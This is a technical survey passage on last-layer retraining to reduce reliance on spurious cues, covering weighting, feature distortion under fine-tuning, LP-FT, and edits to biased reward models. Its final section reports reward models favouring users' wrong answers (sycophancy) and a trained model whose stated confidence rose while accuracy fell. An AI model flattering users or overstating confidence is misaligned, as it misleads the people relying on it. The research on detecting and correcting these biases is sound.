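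In an experiment that closely resembles last-layer retraining, Sagawa and colleagues passed Waterbirds images through a frozen network, expanded the result into varying numbers of random features, and fitted one linear layer, giving each group equal total weight. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 random features, but at most 57.6% once there were enough features to fit every training image. For large models, discarding examples until the groups were equal in size worked much better than weighting. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group, while large networks trained on all the data with weighted groups scored below 40%.

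Discarding examples helps because it removes most of the ordinary ones that a layer based on a noisy core feature would have to memorize. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' choice to discard, although weights can still work if the penalty is strong enough or training stops early. AFR, which depends on weights, originally used early stopping. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that weights also keep their influence on separable data if the loss function falls off polynomially with the margin instead of exponentially.

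### The best weights for last-layer retraining

Many retraining sets fall between these extremes, with more examples than features but not vastly more. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weights for this case. They consider two classes of unequal size rather than groups. Let p be the minority's share of the data, r the ratio of majority to minority examples, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on each minority example that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

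r + (r − 1) δ / (2p − δ)

The usual choice is r, which gives both classes the same total weight. The second term corrects for limited data. A flexible layer can partly memorize heavily weighted examples, which reduces their influence on where it puts the boundary, so they need extra weight.

When the minority share is 20%, r is 4. The best weight is then 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7 with one feature for every five examples, and 13 with three features for every ten. With four or more features for every ten examples, no weight can equalize the errors.

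The correction matters less for accuracy than these weights suggest. In the paper's example with δ = 0.2, its equations give an error rate on the worse class of about 9.4% without weights, 5.7% with a weight of 4 and 5.5% with a weight of 7. Discarding majority examples until the classes are equal gives 9.1%, because it leaves much less data for the same number of features. For separable data, by contrast, discarding beats weighting.

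It is hard to know how many features to count in practice. Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on CelebA, classifying hair as straight or not, and counted only the three directions that explained 99% of the variance in the features. With 20 retraining examples, this raised the weight from about 3.8 to 5.3 and clearly improved accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 examples, the formula did not predict the best weight. The theory also assumes a squared-error loss and features with equal, independent Gaussian noise, so applying it to groups defined by a spurious cue would be an extrapolation.

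### What the L1 penalty does

DFR's L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. The difference matters most when many features carry the same signal. To get a score of 1 from 100 identical features, a layer can give each a weight of 0.01. The squared penalty is then 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, compared with 1 if the layer uses a single feature, while the L1 penalty is 1 either way. The L1 penalty is therefore no smaller when the layer spreads a cue over many features or memorizes through many tiny weights.

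It also sets weights to exactly zero, which leaves roughly 700 of the 2,048 features on Waterbirds (65% dropped) and 80 on skin lesions (96% dropped). Le and colleagues note that other researchers have removed 60 to 70% of the weights in whole networks with almost no loss of accuracy, so many of the features dropped on Waterbirds may have been redundant.

The penalty removes features that add little to predictions on the retraining set, whether or not they respond to the cue. Features that respond to both the lesion and the patch can therefore remain.

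The L1 penalty may not be essential either. Kirichenko and colleagues measured its benefit against using no L1 penalty, but did not compare it with a squared penalty. LaBonte and colleagues used a squared penalty and scored almost as well on Waterbirds.

### Fitting without knowing the cue

Whitening can reduce reliance on a cue that nobody has identified. Holstege and colleagues chose the penalty strength for their basic linear layers without group labels, using class-balanced accuracy on validation data. Whitening is therefore a low-effort option when group labels are unavailable, particularly for image models.

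But without any information about the cue, it is hard to check whether whitening has helped. A layer that relies less on the cue may score worse on ordinary validation data because of the trade-off described earlier, which *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also proves for its own setting. Finding out whether the layer has improved requires examples in which the cue and the label disagree.

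## Freezing the features or fine-tuning every layer

The methods described so far freeze the features and change only the last layer. The usual alternative is to fine-tune every layer, which can improve the features but can also damage them. Kumar and colleagues attributed linear probing's better performance than fine-tuning on unfamiliar data to this damage. Freezing the features can also reduce reliance on some spurious cues, but not on others.

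### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues analysed a model with two linear layers:

f(x) = v · Bx

The feature extractor is a matrix B that turns an input with d coordinates into k features, and the last layer has weights v. The correct answers come from a model of the same form, and pretraining has produced a B close to the correct one. Linear probing fits only v to the training examples, while full fine-tuning changes v and B together. Both minimize the squared error.

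The training inputs span only some of the possible directions, and test inputs can also point in the remaining ones. The paper suggests typical sizes of 10,000 input coordinates, 100 features and training inputs that span about 5,000 dimensions.

For one training example, gradient descent changes B by an amount proportional to

(y − f(x)) v xᵀ

Suppose u is a direction perpendicular to every training input. This update changes Bu by an amount proportional to x · u, which is zero, so Bu never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along the training directions but not along directions perpendicular to them, an effect called feature distortion. The last layer adapts to the changed features, but on unfamiliar inputs it also has to use the unchanged ones.

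### An example with two input coordinates

Let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). Pretraining has produced a single feature, B = (0.707, 0.707), which points in the same direction as the true weights. The last layer is a single number v, which starts at 0. All the training inputs, such as (2, 0), lie on the first axis. The correct answer for (2, 0) is 2.

Linear probing only has to scale the feature. Solving v × 0.707 = 1 gives v = 1.414, so the combined weights on the two coordinates are (1, 1). The model is also right on the second axis, which was not in the training data.

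Fine-tuning changes v and B₁, while B₂ stays at 0.707. It stops when vB₁ = 1, but many pairs of numbers satisfy this. With very small steps, v changes at a rate proportional to (1 − vB₁)B₁, and B₁ at a rate proportional to (1 − vB₁)v. This means that v² and B₁² grow equally fast, so v² − B₁² keeps its starting value of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Putting B₁ = 1/v into this gives

v² − 1/v² = −0.5

The solution is v ≈ 0.884 and B₁ ≈ 1.132. The combined weights are then (1, 0.884 × 0.707), or about (1, 0.62). The fine-tuned model is correct on every training input, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 0.62 instead of 1.

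Stopping early would not help, because v rises steadily throughout training. As v rises, the weight on the second axis rises from 0 to 0.62 and is closest to the correct value at the end.

The result depends on the quality of the pretrained feature. If pretraining had produced (0.6, 0.8) instead, probing would give the weights (1, 1.33) and fine-tuning would give about (1, 0.73), which is slightly closer to the truth. The error from fine-tuning then partly cancels the error from pretraining.

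### The general result

The main theorem extends this to many features. It applies when the last layer starts at zero or at random values, the pretrained features are accurate enough, and the unseen directions overlap with those the features use. Under these conditions, the error of full fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs stays above a fixed positive amount throughout training.

The proof relies on a conserved quantity like v² − B₁². The model can be right in the unseen directions, where the features don't change, only if its last layer comes close to the correct one. The last layer starts far from it, and because of the conserved quantity, the features must change as the last layer moves. If it moves far enough, the features along the training directions change so much that the model makes errors there instead.

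Kumar and colleagues also proved that as the pretrained features get closer to perfect, probing's error on unfamiliar inputs becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On inputs like the training data, fine-tuning does better whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

### Ten tests on images

The experiments used ten test sets that differ from the training data. The models were ResNet-50s with several kinds of pretraining and, for the four ImageNet tests, a CLIP vision transformer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

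| Training images | Test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | STL, a different photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, new images collected in nearly the same way | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Living-17, some kinds of each animal | Other kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30, some kinds of each object | Other kinds of the same objects | 60.7 | 63.2 |
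| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close replication | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, unusually difficult photographs | 27.8 | 45.7 |
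| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on new images of the same kind as the training data, compared with 82.9% for probing. On the unfamiliar images, probing led by seven points, mostly because of large differences on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

Fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets designed to resemble their training data. It was also more accurate when the pretrained features were weaker. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the pretrained network for Living-17 with one that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, accuracy on the unfamiliar animals was 71% with fine-tuning and 66% with probing.

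The researchers ran two further checks on this explanation. When they used the unfamiliar test images to decide when to stop training, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%, so training for too long doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning did worse. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar animals and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. In the linear model, features in unseen directions don't move at all, but in this test the features of unfamiliar images moved almost 90% as far as the others.

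The comparison may also depend on how the models are trained. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023), probing again clearly beat fine-tuning on Living-17 and DomainNet. But after training on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning did better on both STL and CIFAR-10.1, averaging 87.5% against 81.9% for probing. The STL result is the opposite of the earlier one.

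### Probing first, then fine-tuning

In the two-coordinate example, fine-tuning does harm because the last layer starts at the wrong value. If v started at 1.414, the training error would already be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend LP-FT, which first fits the last layer by linear probing and then fine-tunes every layer from there.

LP-FT averaged 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, better than either method alone. It even did best on CIFAR-10.1, with 93.5%. On the familiar Living-17 images, it changed the features about one-seventeenth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The supporting proof covers only perfect pretrained features, for which probing alone would work just as well, so the evidence for LP-FT is mainly experimental.

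How far the second stage moves the model also matters. Trivedi and colleagues got acceptable results from LP-FT on Living-17 and DomainNet only with very small learning rates and with some of the network's normalization settings frozen. On these datasets, LP-FT stayed close to the probe it started from.

Later work supports LP-FT in some settings. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) tested it in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data and then adapt it to their own needs. LP-FT consistently beat the standard ways of adapting the model and distorted the shared features less. On DomainNet, models with more distorted features lost more accuracy across all participants' data. The paper's theory uses a two-layer linear network and assumes that participants differ in how inputs relate to labels,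 and sometimes also in the inputs themselves.

The newest theory is less favourable to freezing the features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies tasks that require a feature the network did not learn in pretraining. In the paper's simulation, the correct answer depended on 21 features, and the network already had 20 of them. The training set contained 4,000 examples with 500 input coordinates each.

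Probing alone preserved the 20 features but could not learn the missing one, so its error stopped falling. LP-FT did well at first, then got worse. It delayed the distortion but ended with about as much as full fine-tuning. During probing, the last layer weights the old features to partly make up for the missing one. Once the network starts to learn the missing feature, these weights have to change again, and the old features change with them.

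Two other methods did better, although they needed more training. One used a much lower learning rate for the earlier layer than for the last layer. The other penalized moving the earlier layer's weights away from their pretrained values. With a lower learning rate, the old features hardly change, but an unused neuron with very small incoming weights can still quickly learn the missing feature.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that this works in an idealized case with independent features and a last layer that adjusts instantly. The number of examples needed grows with the number of input coordinates but not with the number of features the network already has.

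Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite on Living-17, where LP-FT beat both using a higher learning rate for the last layer and penalizing changes to the weights. But the tasks differ. Living-17 consists of ImageNet animals, so a network pretrained on ImageNet probably has most of the features it needs. The simulation is closer to a repair in which the frozen features lack the core feature, so the earlier layers have to change to some extent.

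### Frozen features and biased data

This theory doesn't imply that a probe will ignore a spurious cue. Feature distortion causes errors in directions that the training inputs don't cover, but the Waterbirds training images cover both kinds of bird and both kinds of background. The test images only combine them in different proportions.

Zhang and Ré's probe on frozen CLIP features still relied on the background and scored 7.9% on the worst Waterbirds group. A small two-layer network trained on the same features and biased images scored 60.8%, so the features were not the main obstacle. On Living-17, where the training groups were about equal in size, worst-group accuracy rose from 6.0% without any training on the task to 53.3% with a linear probe. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% on Waterbirds with unmodified ImageNet features and group-balanced data, so the balance of the data probably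 explains much of the gap between 7.9% and 88.7%, although the pretrained models differ.

Probes on language models can learn spurious cues in the same way. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested whether frozen language models represent how well someone writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 learner texts from nine collections in seven languages, rated on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). They fitted linear and nonlinear probes on the features of seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters.

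The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human ratings and penalizes large errors more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The probes averaged 0.587 when the training and test texts came from the same collections, but only 0.379 when the test texts came from a collection left out of the training data.

The make-up of the data may explain this. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 are rated A2 or B1, the second and third levels. In one of the English collections, 487 of 488 texts are rated B1 or higher. A probe can therefore predict the level fairly well by recognizing the language, topic or type of exercise. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes did this instead of finding a general measure of proficiency.

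Some of the drop may come from differences in how people assigned the ratings in each collection. The researchers compared the probes with a simple model that used only text length, sentence length and word length. The probes beat it by 0.141 on familiar collections and by 0.043 on new ones. The simple model's score also fell, by about 0.11, which suggests that new collections are harder to rate with any method. But the probes lost about 70% of their lead, so most of their gain from the language models' features did not carry over.

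### Probing and fine-tuning on the same cue

Trivedi and colleagues compared the methods on a ten-class version of Dominoes. Each image paired a CIFAR-10 photograph, which determined the label, with a handwritten digit as the cue. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They tested on photographs from STL, once with digits that matched the label and once with random digits. The drop in accuracy between the two tests measures how much a model relies on the digit. The table shows both accuracies in percent, with matching digits first.

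| Training images in which the digit matches | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.6 → 79.1 | 98.1 → 60.2 | 97.9 → 84.2 |
| 99% | 93.9 → 78.6 | 99.3 → 36.3 | 94.8 → 78.1 |
| 100% | 95.1 → 77.0 | 97.9 → 27.0 | 95.9 → 75.5 |

Freezing the features helped a great deal here. With random digits, the fine-tuned models dropped 38 to 71 points, but the probes dropped only 12 to 18. The probes still learned to use the digit, and used it more as the correlation grew stronger. LP-FT was best when 5% of the training images were exceptions. With fewer exceptions, its fine-tuning stage slightly increased the model's reliance on the digit.

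The contrast with CLIP on Waterbirds may come from what the pretrained features represent best. A network pretrained on ImageNet has seen many photographs of objects and few handwritten digits, so a linear layer can probably read the photograph from its features more easily than the digit. In Waterbirds, the type of background may be easier to read than the type of bird. If so, freezing helps when the core feature is easier to read from the pretrained features than the cue, and can do harm when the cue is easier to read.

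The probe can also make the fine-tuning that follows less effective. Trivedi and colleagues warn that if the probe already fits the training data using simple features, little error remains to push the network towards more complex ones. They changed the probing stage to discourage reliance on simple features, for example by perturbing the features during training. On Dominoes, this raised LP-FT's accuracy with random digits by at least two percentage points. On real images, the gains ranged from almost nothing on Living-17 to an average of about two points across STL and CIFAR-10.1.

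Training can also keep the features nearly fixed without freezing them. In the near-linear regime, the weights move so little that the network's output is almost a linear function of them. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compared this regime with ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Early on, the near-linear models were less sensitive to the cue and had higher test accuracy. Later the runs converged, and ordinary training finished slightly ahead on Waterbirds. Keeping the features nearly fixed delayed the model's reliance on the cue but did not prevent it.

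Other choices can matter as much as whether to freeze the features. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained ResNets of five sizes on Waterbirds and CelebA, either fine-tuning every layer or training only the last. On Waterbirds, larger networks improved worst-group accuracy much more when the classes were balanced, under both training methods. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy but did not change the effect of size.

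The method of balancing the classes mattered when every layer was trained. On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the rare class more often or weighting it more heavily improved worst-group accuracy at first, but the gain disappeared during long training. The researchers think the network overfits the few examples in the smallest group. Discarding examples from the larger class avoided this on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds, because it reduced the 184 images of landbirds on water to about 56.

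LaBonte and colleagues got the best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding some of the larger class, then drawing the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. Worst-group accuracy reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments with this method. Discarding alone reached 74.1% on CelebA, close to the 73.7% from class-balanced last-layer retraining in the team's 2023 work, although the setups differ. A poor result from full fine-tuning can therefore reflect how the classes were balanced or how long training lasted, as well as damage to the features.

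### Choosing which layers to change

Another option is to fine-tune some other subset of the layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, divided networks into a few blocks of layers. They trained each network on a large dataset, then adapted one block at a time to a small labelled set from new conditions. The table shows percent accuracy under those conditions.

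| New conditions | Best part to adapt | Before | Best part only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other corruptions | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet images with similar corruptions | First block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Living-17, other kinds of animals | Middle block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30, other kinds of objects | Middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
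| CIFAR-10 with the labels in reverse order | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds with balanced groups | Last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA with balanced groups | Last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

The best layers to fine-tune depend on how the new data differ from the original training data. Corruption changes the pixels, so the first block has to adapt. Reversed labels leave the images unchanged and change only what the final features should predict, so the last layer has to adapt. A spurious cue resembles the reversed-label case if the network has already learned the core feature.

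Two-layer networks with ReLU hidden units, which output zero for any negative input, show why retraining the wrong layer may fail. Suppose that all of a network's hidden units are active on the original data and the new inputs have the opposite sign. Every feature is then zero, so retraining the last layer can't recover the answer, but reversing the signs of the first layer's weights can. If the labels change sign instead, reversing the signs of the last layer's weights corrects the output. Retraining the first layer may not, because ReLU features with positive last-layer weights can't produce a negative output.

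Lee and colleagues tested the same idea by adding noise to the weights of one block in a trained network. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining every layer and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. When the noise was in the last layer, retraining that layer gave 91.8% and retraining every layer gave 91.3%.

The advantage of fine-tuning only one part depends on the training method and the amount of data. On tissue images from a new hospital, tuning the best single part beat full fine-tuning by 3.3 points with stochastic gradient descent, but by only 0.5 points with AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer. On satellite images, a large vision transformer did slightly better with full fine-tuning (52.9%) than with only one part tuned (52.4%). On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap narrowed as the adaptation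 set grew.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the adaptation set had 100 images from each of the four groups. The scores before adaptation are below the 50% that guessing would give on balanced groups, so these are probably worst-group accuracies. Changing only the last layer beat changing every layer by 1.9 points on Waterbirds, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the scores, and by 4.0 points on CelebA. But fine-tuning every layer on the same balanced images raised the scores by more than 50 points on both datasets, so once balanced data are available, the choice between changing the last layer and changing all layers matters comparatively little on these benchmarks.

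## Reward models that score answers by the wrong features

Among large language models, reward models are the closest match to the image classifiers. A reward model scores answers, and developers then train another language model to write answers that score well. The usual design, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, is a language model with a small linear layer at the end:

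r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h is the list of features at the answer's last token (roughly, its last word). As with the classifiers, we can freeze the features and change only w.

### Training on pairs of answers

The training data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents as a softmax over two options, turns the scores r⁺ and r⁻ of the preferred and rejected answers into the probability that people prefer the first:

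P = e^(r⁺) / (e^(r⁺) + e^(r⁻)) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimizes −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻). This loss is log 2, or about 0.693, when both answers get the same score, and *OR Else* (2026) points out that it approaches zero as the preferred answer's lead grows. With a lead of two points, P is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

If the last layer is linear, the constant b cancels and the loss becomes

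log(1 + exp(−w · (h⁺ − h⁻)))

This is the logistic regression that DFR uses, with the difference between two answers' features in place of one image's features.

Length becomes a cue if the longer answer is the better one in most training pairs. The exceptions are the pairs in which the shorter answer is better. A confident tone can become a cue in the same way, as can agreement with the user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy.

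Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, collected 1,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human votes. In each pair, the voter preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. On average, five reward models scored the preferred answer higher in only 32.8% of these pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why optimization makes the errors worse

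A reward model's errors influence what another model learns. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of that training is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

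where π_ref is the original model, π is the optimized one, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model adds one undeserved point for a confident tone. Compared with an equally good answer without that tone, the confident answer becomes e^(1/β) times more likely than it was. That is about 7 times with β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times with β = 0.1.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analysed this problem for a two-layer network. They point out that a reward model with a small average error on the original model's answers can still lead to a poor optimized model, because the exponential magnifies errors where rewards are high. Their procedure learns the features first, then freezes them and fits the last layer with extra weight on high-reward examples. In practice, those weights have to come from an imperfect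 reward model, which their bounds show adds further error and narrows the range of β that works.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that a reward based only on length could reproduce most of the improvement from existing reward models.

### Removing a direction from the features

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several biases in five reward models and tried to correct them with a linear method. Four of the models were recent and near the top of a public ranking. The fifth was older and based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

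For each bias, they collected answers with and without the unwanted property and averaged the features of each set. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed this direction from the features just before the last layer:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the part of h along p disappears completely. If the last layer is linear, this is the same as keeping the features and changing the weights:

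w_new = w − α (w · p) p

So the method amounts to an edit of the last layer, although it does not refit that layer as DFR does.

A hypothetical reward model has weights of 2 on quality and 1 on length. If p points exactly along length, the new weights are 2 and 0. But if the longer examples also tended to be better, p might be (0.6, 0.8). Then w · p = 2, and the new weights are 0.8 and −0.6. The edit removes more than half the weight on quality and makes the model penalize length. The examples that define p therefore need to differ in the unwanted property and in as little else as possible.

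### Biases that a linear correction reduced

To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average), and then with a wordier version of the same correct answer (about 480 words). The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model gave the correct answer the higher score, before and after the correction.

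| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The older DeBERTa model rewarded length, while the four newer models penalized it. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they went too far. The correction for length nearly closed the gap for three models but had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B. It left the DeBERTa model slightly below chance, so its high score on long answers had come from favoring length, not from recognizing correct mathematics.

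All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, adding the phrase had an effect that ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The corrected models still tended to favour direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on the others.

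The correction had mixed results for position bias, in which reward models scored the same answer differently depending on where it appeared in a list of options. On multiple-choice mathematics, it reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3 for the DeBERTa model, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

The corrections hardly changed general accuracy. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% after the length, position and uncertainty corrections together. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The correction can evidently remove a bias with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't noticeably improve the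 newer models' choices on this task.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question and tested whether the reward model's choice changed. On questions the models judged correctly without a suggestion, they favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

Removing a direction for agreement also made the models accept correct suggestions less often. On one set of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted 16.0% of wrong suggestions, down from 36.5%, but on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it accepted only 16.8% of correct suggestions, down from 57.0%. On multiple-choice mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions more often after the removal (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct ones much less often.

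The direction separates agreement from disagreement, so removing it affects both justified and unjustified agreement. A better correction would need to tell the two apart. Fein and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could do this from the features. Its area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was between 0.49 and 0.77. The same test for length gave between 0.84 and 1.00. The features may therefore fail one of the conditions for a last-layer repair, that a linear layer can separate the core feature from the cue.

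They also found that rewards depend on which language model's writing style an answer resembles. For ten language models, they calculated how likely each was to produce a given answer compared with the others. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.37 for one pair of models. The paper also classes this bias as resistant to linear correction, though on weaker evidence. In the paper's test, a linear classifier detected style with scores of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction reduced these to between 0.53 and 0.62.

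### Editing the last layer with examples that fool the model

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's own mistakes to choose which directions to remove. Shuang Liu is the first author of both this paper and *BiasReducer*. The researchers built 784 pairs of answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw, such as a false claim of authority or a missing caveat. The flawed answers were about as long as the good ones, so length could not explain a preference for the flawed answers. The researchers also added 419 general-purpose pairs from an existing benchmark.

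The method uses only the training pairs in which the reward model scored the flawed answer higher. For each type of flaw, it averages the difference in features between the flawed and good answers, then removes the resulting directions from the last-layer weights, w. The researchers set the strength of the removal, α, between 1.1 and 2.5, and any value above 1 reverses the reward model's preference along those directions.

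The edit targeted the three or four types of flaw that each of eight reward models handled worst. With about 160 training pairs in all, it raised average accuracy on those types from 62.3% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with general preference data, reached 69.6%. These averages come from the individual models' scores; the paper's summary gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning hardly changed some of the models, so stronger fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap. On the other types of flaw, the edit raised accuracy slightly for five models and lowered it by up to two points for three.

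*BiasReducer* covers seven properties, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. It learns a direction for each property from natural differences between answers and, for most properties, also from deliberate rewrites. For a new set of answers, it then edits the last layer to reduce the influence of the properties that affect the scores most. This step does not require data on which answers people preferred. The table shows average accuracy over five reward models, in percent. The pairs from human votes are those described earlier.

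| Test | Original | Better of two fine-tuning methods | Edited last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard (plain good answers against polished bad ones) | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Pairs from human votes | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench (seven superficial biases) | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

At least the first two tests contain only pairs in which the cue favours the wrong answer. A model that preferred short, plain answers would do well on them, so they can't rule out overcorrection. For the classifiers, this would be like reporting accuracy for waterbirds pictured on land but not for those pictured on water. The method gives some protection against overcorrection by limiting how far accuracy may fall on ordinary preference data.

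Training language models against the edited scores provides more convincing evidence. Answers from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, grew from 274 to 331 words when it was trained with the original version of one reward model, but only to 285 words with the edited version. An AI judge rated their quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original scores and 4.53 with the edited ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was nearly the same (4.02 and 4.01), but answers were shorter and less sycophantic with the edited scores. Changing only the last layer of a reward model can therefore improve the behaviour of a model trained against it.

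### Frozen features and retrained features

Some researchers train only a small scorer from the start. *OR Else* describes a reward model that puts a trainable two-layer head on a frozen one-billion-parameter language model. The head has about a million parameters, was fitted on 8,000 preference pairs, and can combine features in ways that a linear layer can't.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear head on the frozen features of a vision-language model is enough for a strong reward model. Which signals the head used depended on the training pairs, and models with similar benchmark scores could specialize in different things. Retraining the head on checked outputs of the captioning model made it better at choosing among that model's captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. Retraining the last layer of the image classifiers involved a similar trade-off.

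Other methods change the features as well. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a second model to predict the reward that comes from length. It then trains the reward model on the loss

|ρ(r, r̂)| + Bradley-Terry loss

where ρ is the correlation between the reward r and the second model's prediction r̂. The two models take turns, with eight training steps each. ODIN, a 2024 method that *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes, splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, and discards the length part before training the language model. Methods of this kind generally address one known bias at a time.

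*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regularization term to reward model training. Language models trained with this reward model beat their starting model in more comparisons than models trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty did.

The studies use different models and tests, so their results don't show whether freezing the features is better. *HARVE* and *BiasReducer* make more direct comparisons, in which editing the last layer did better on average than fine-tuning. On JudgeBiasBench, however, fine-tuning did better for two of the five reward models.

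### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that removing one bias can make optimization exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B against the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The experiment compared penalty weights of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

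Confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that the model needed.

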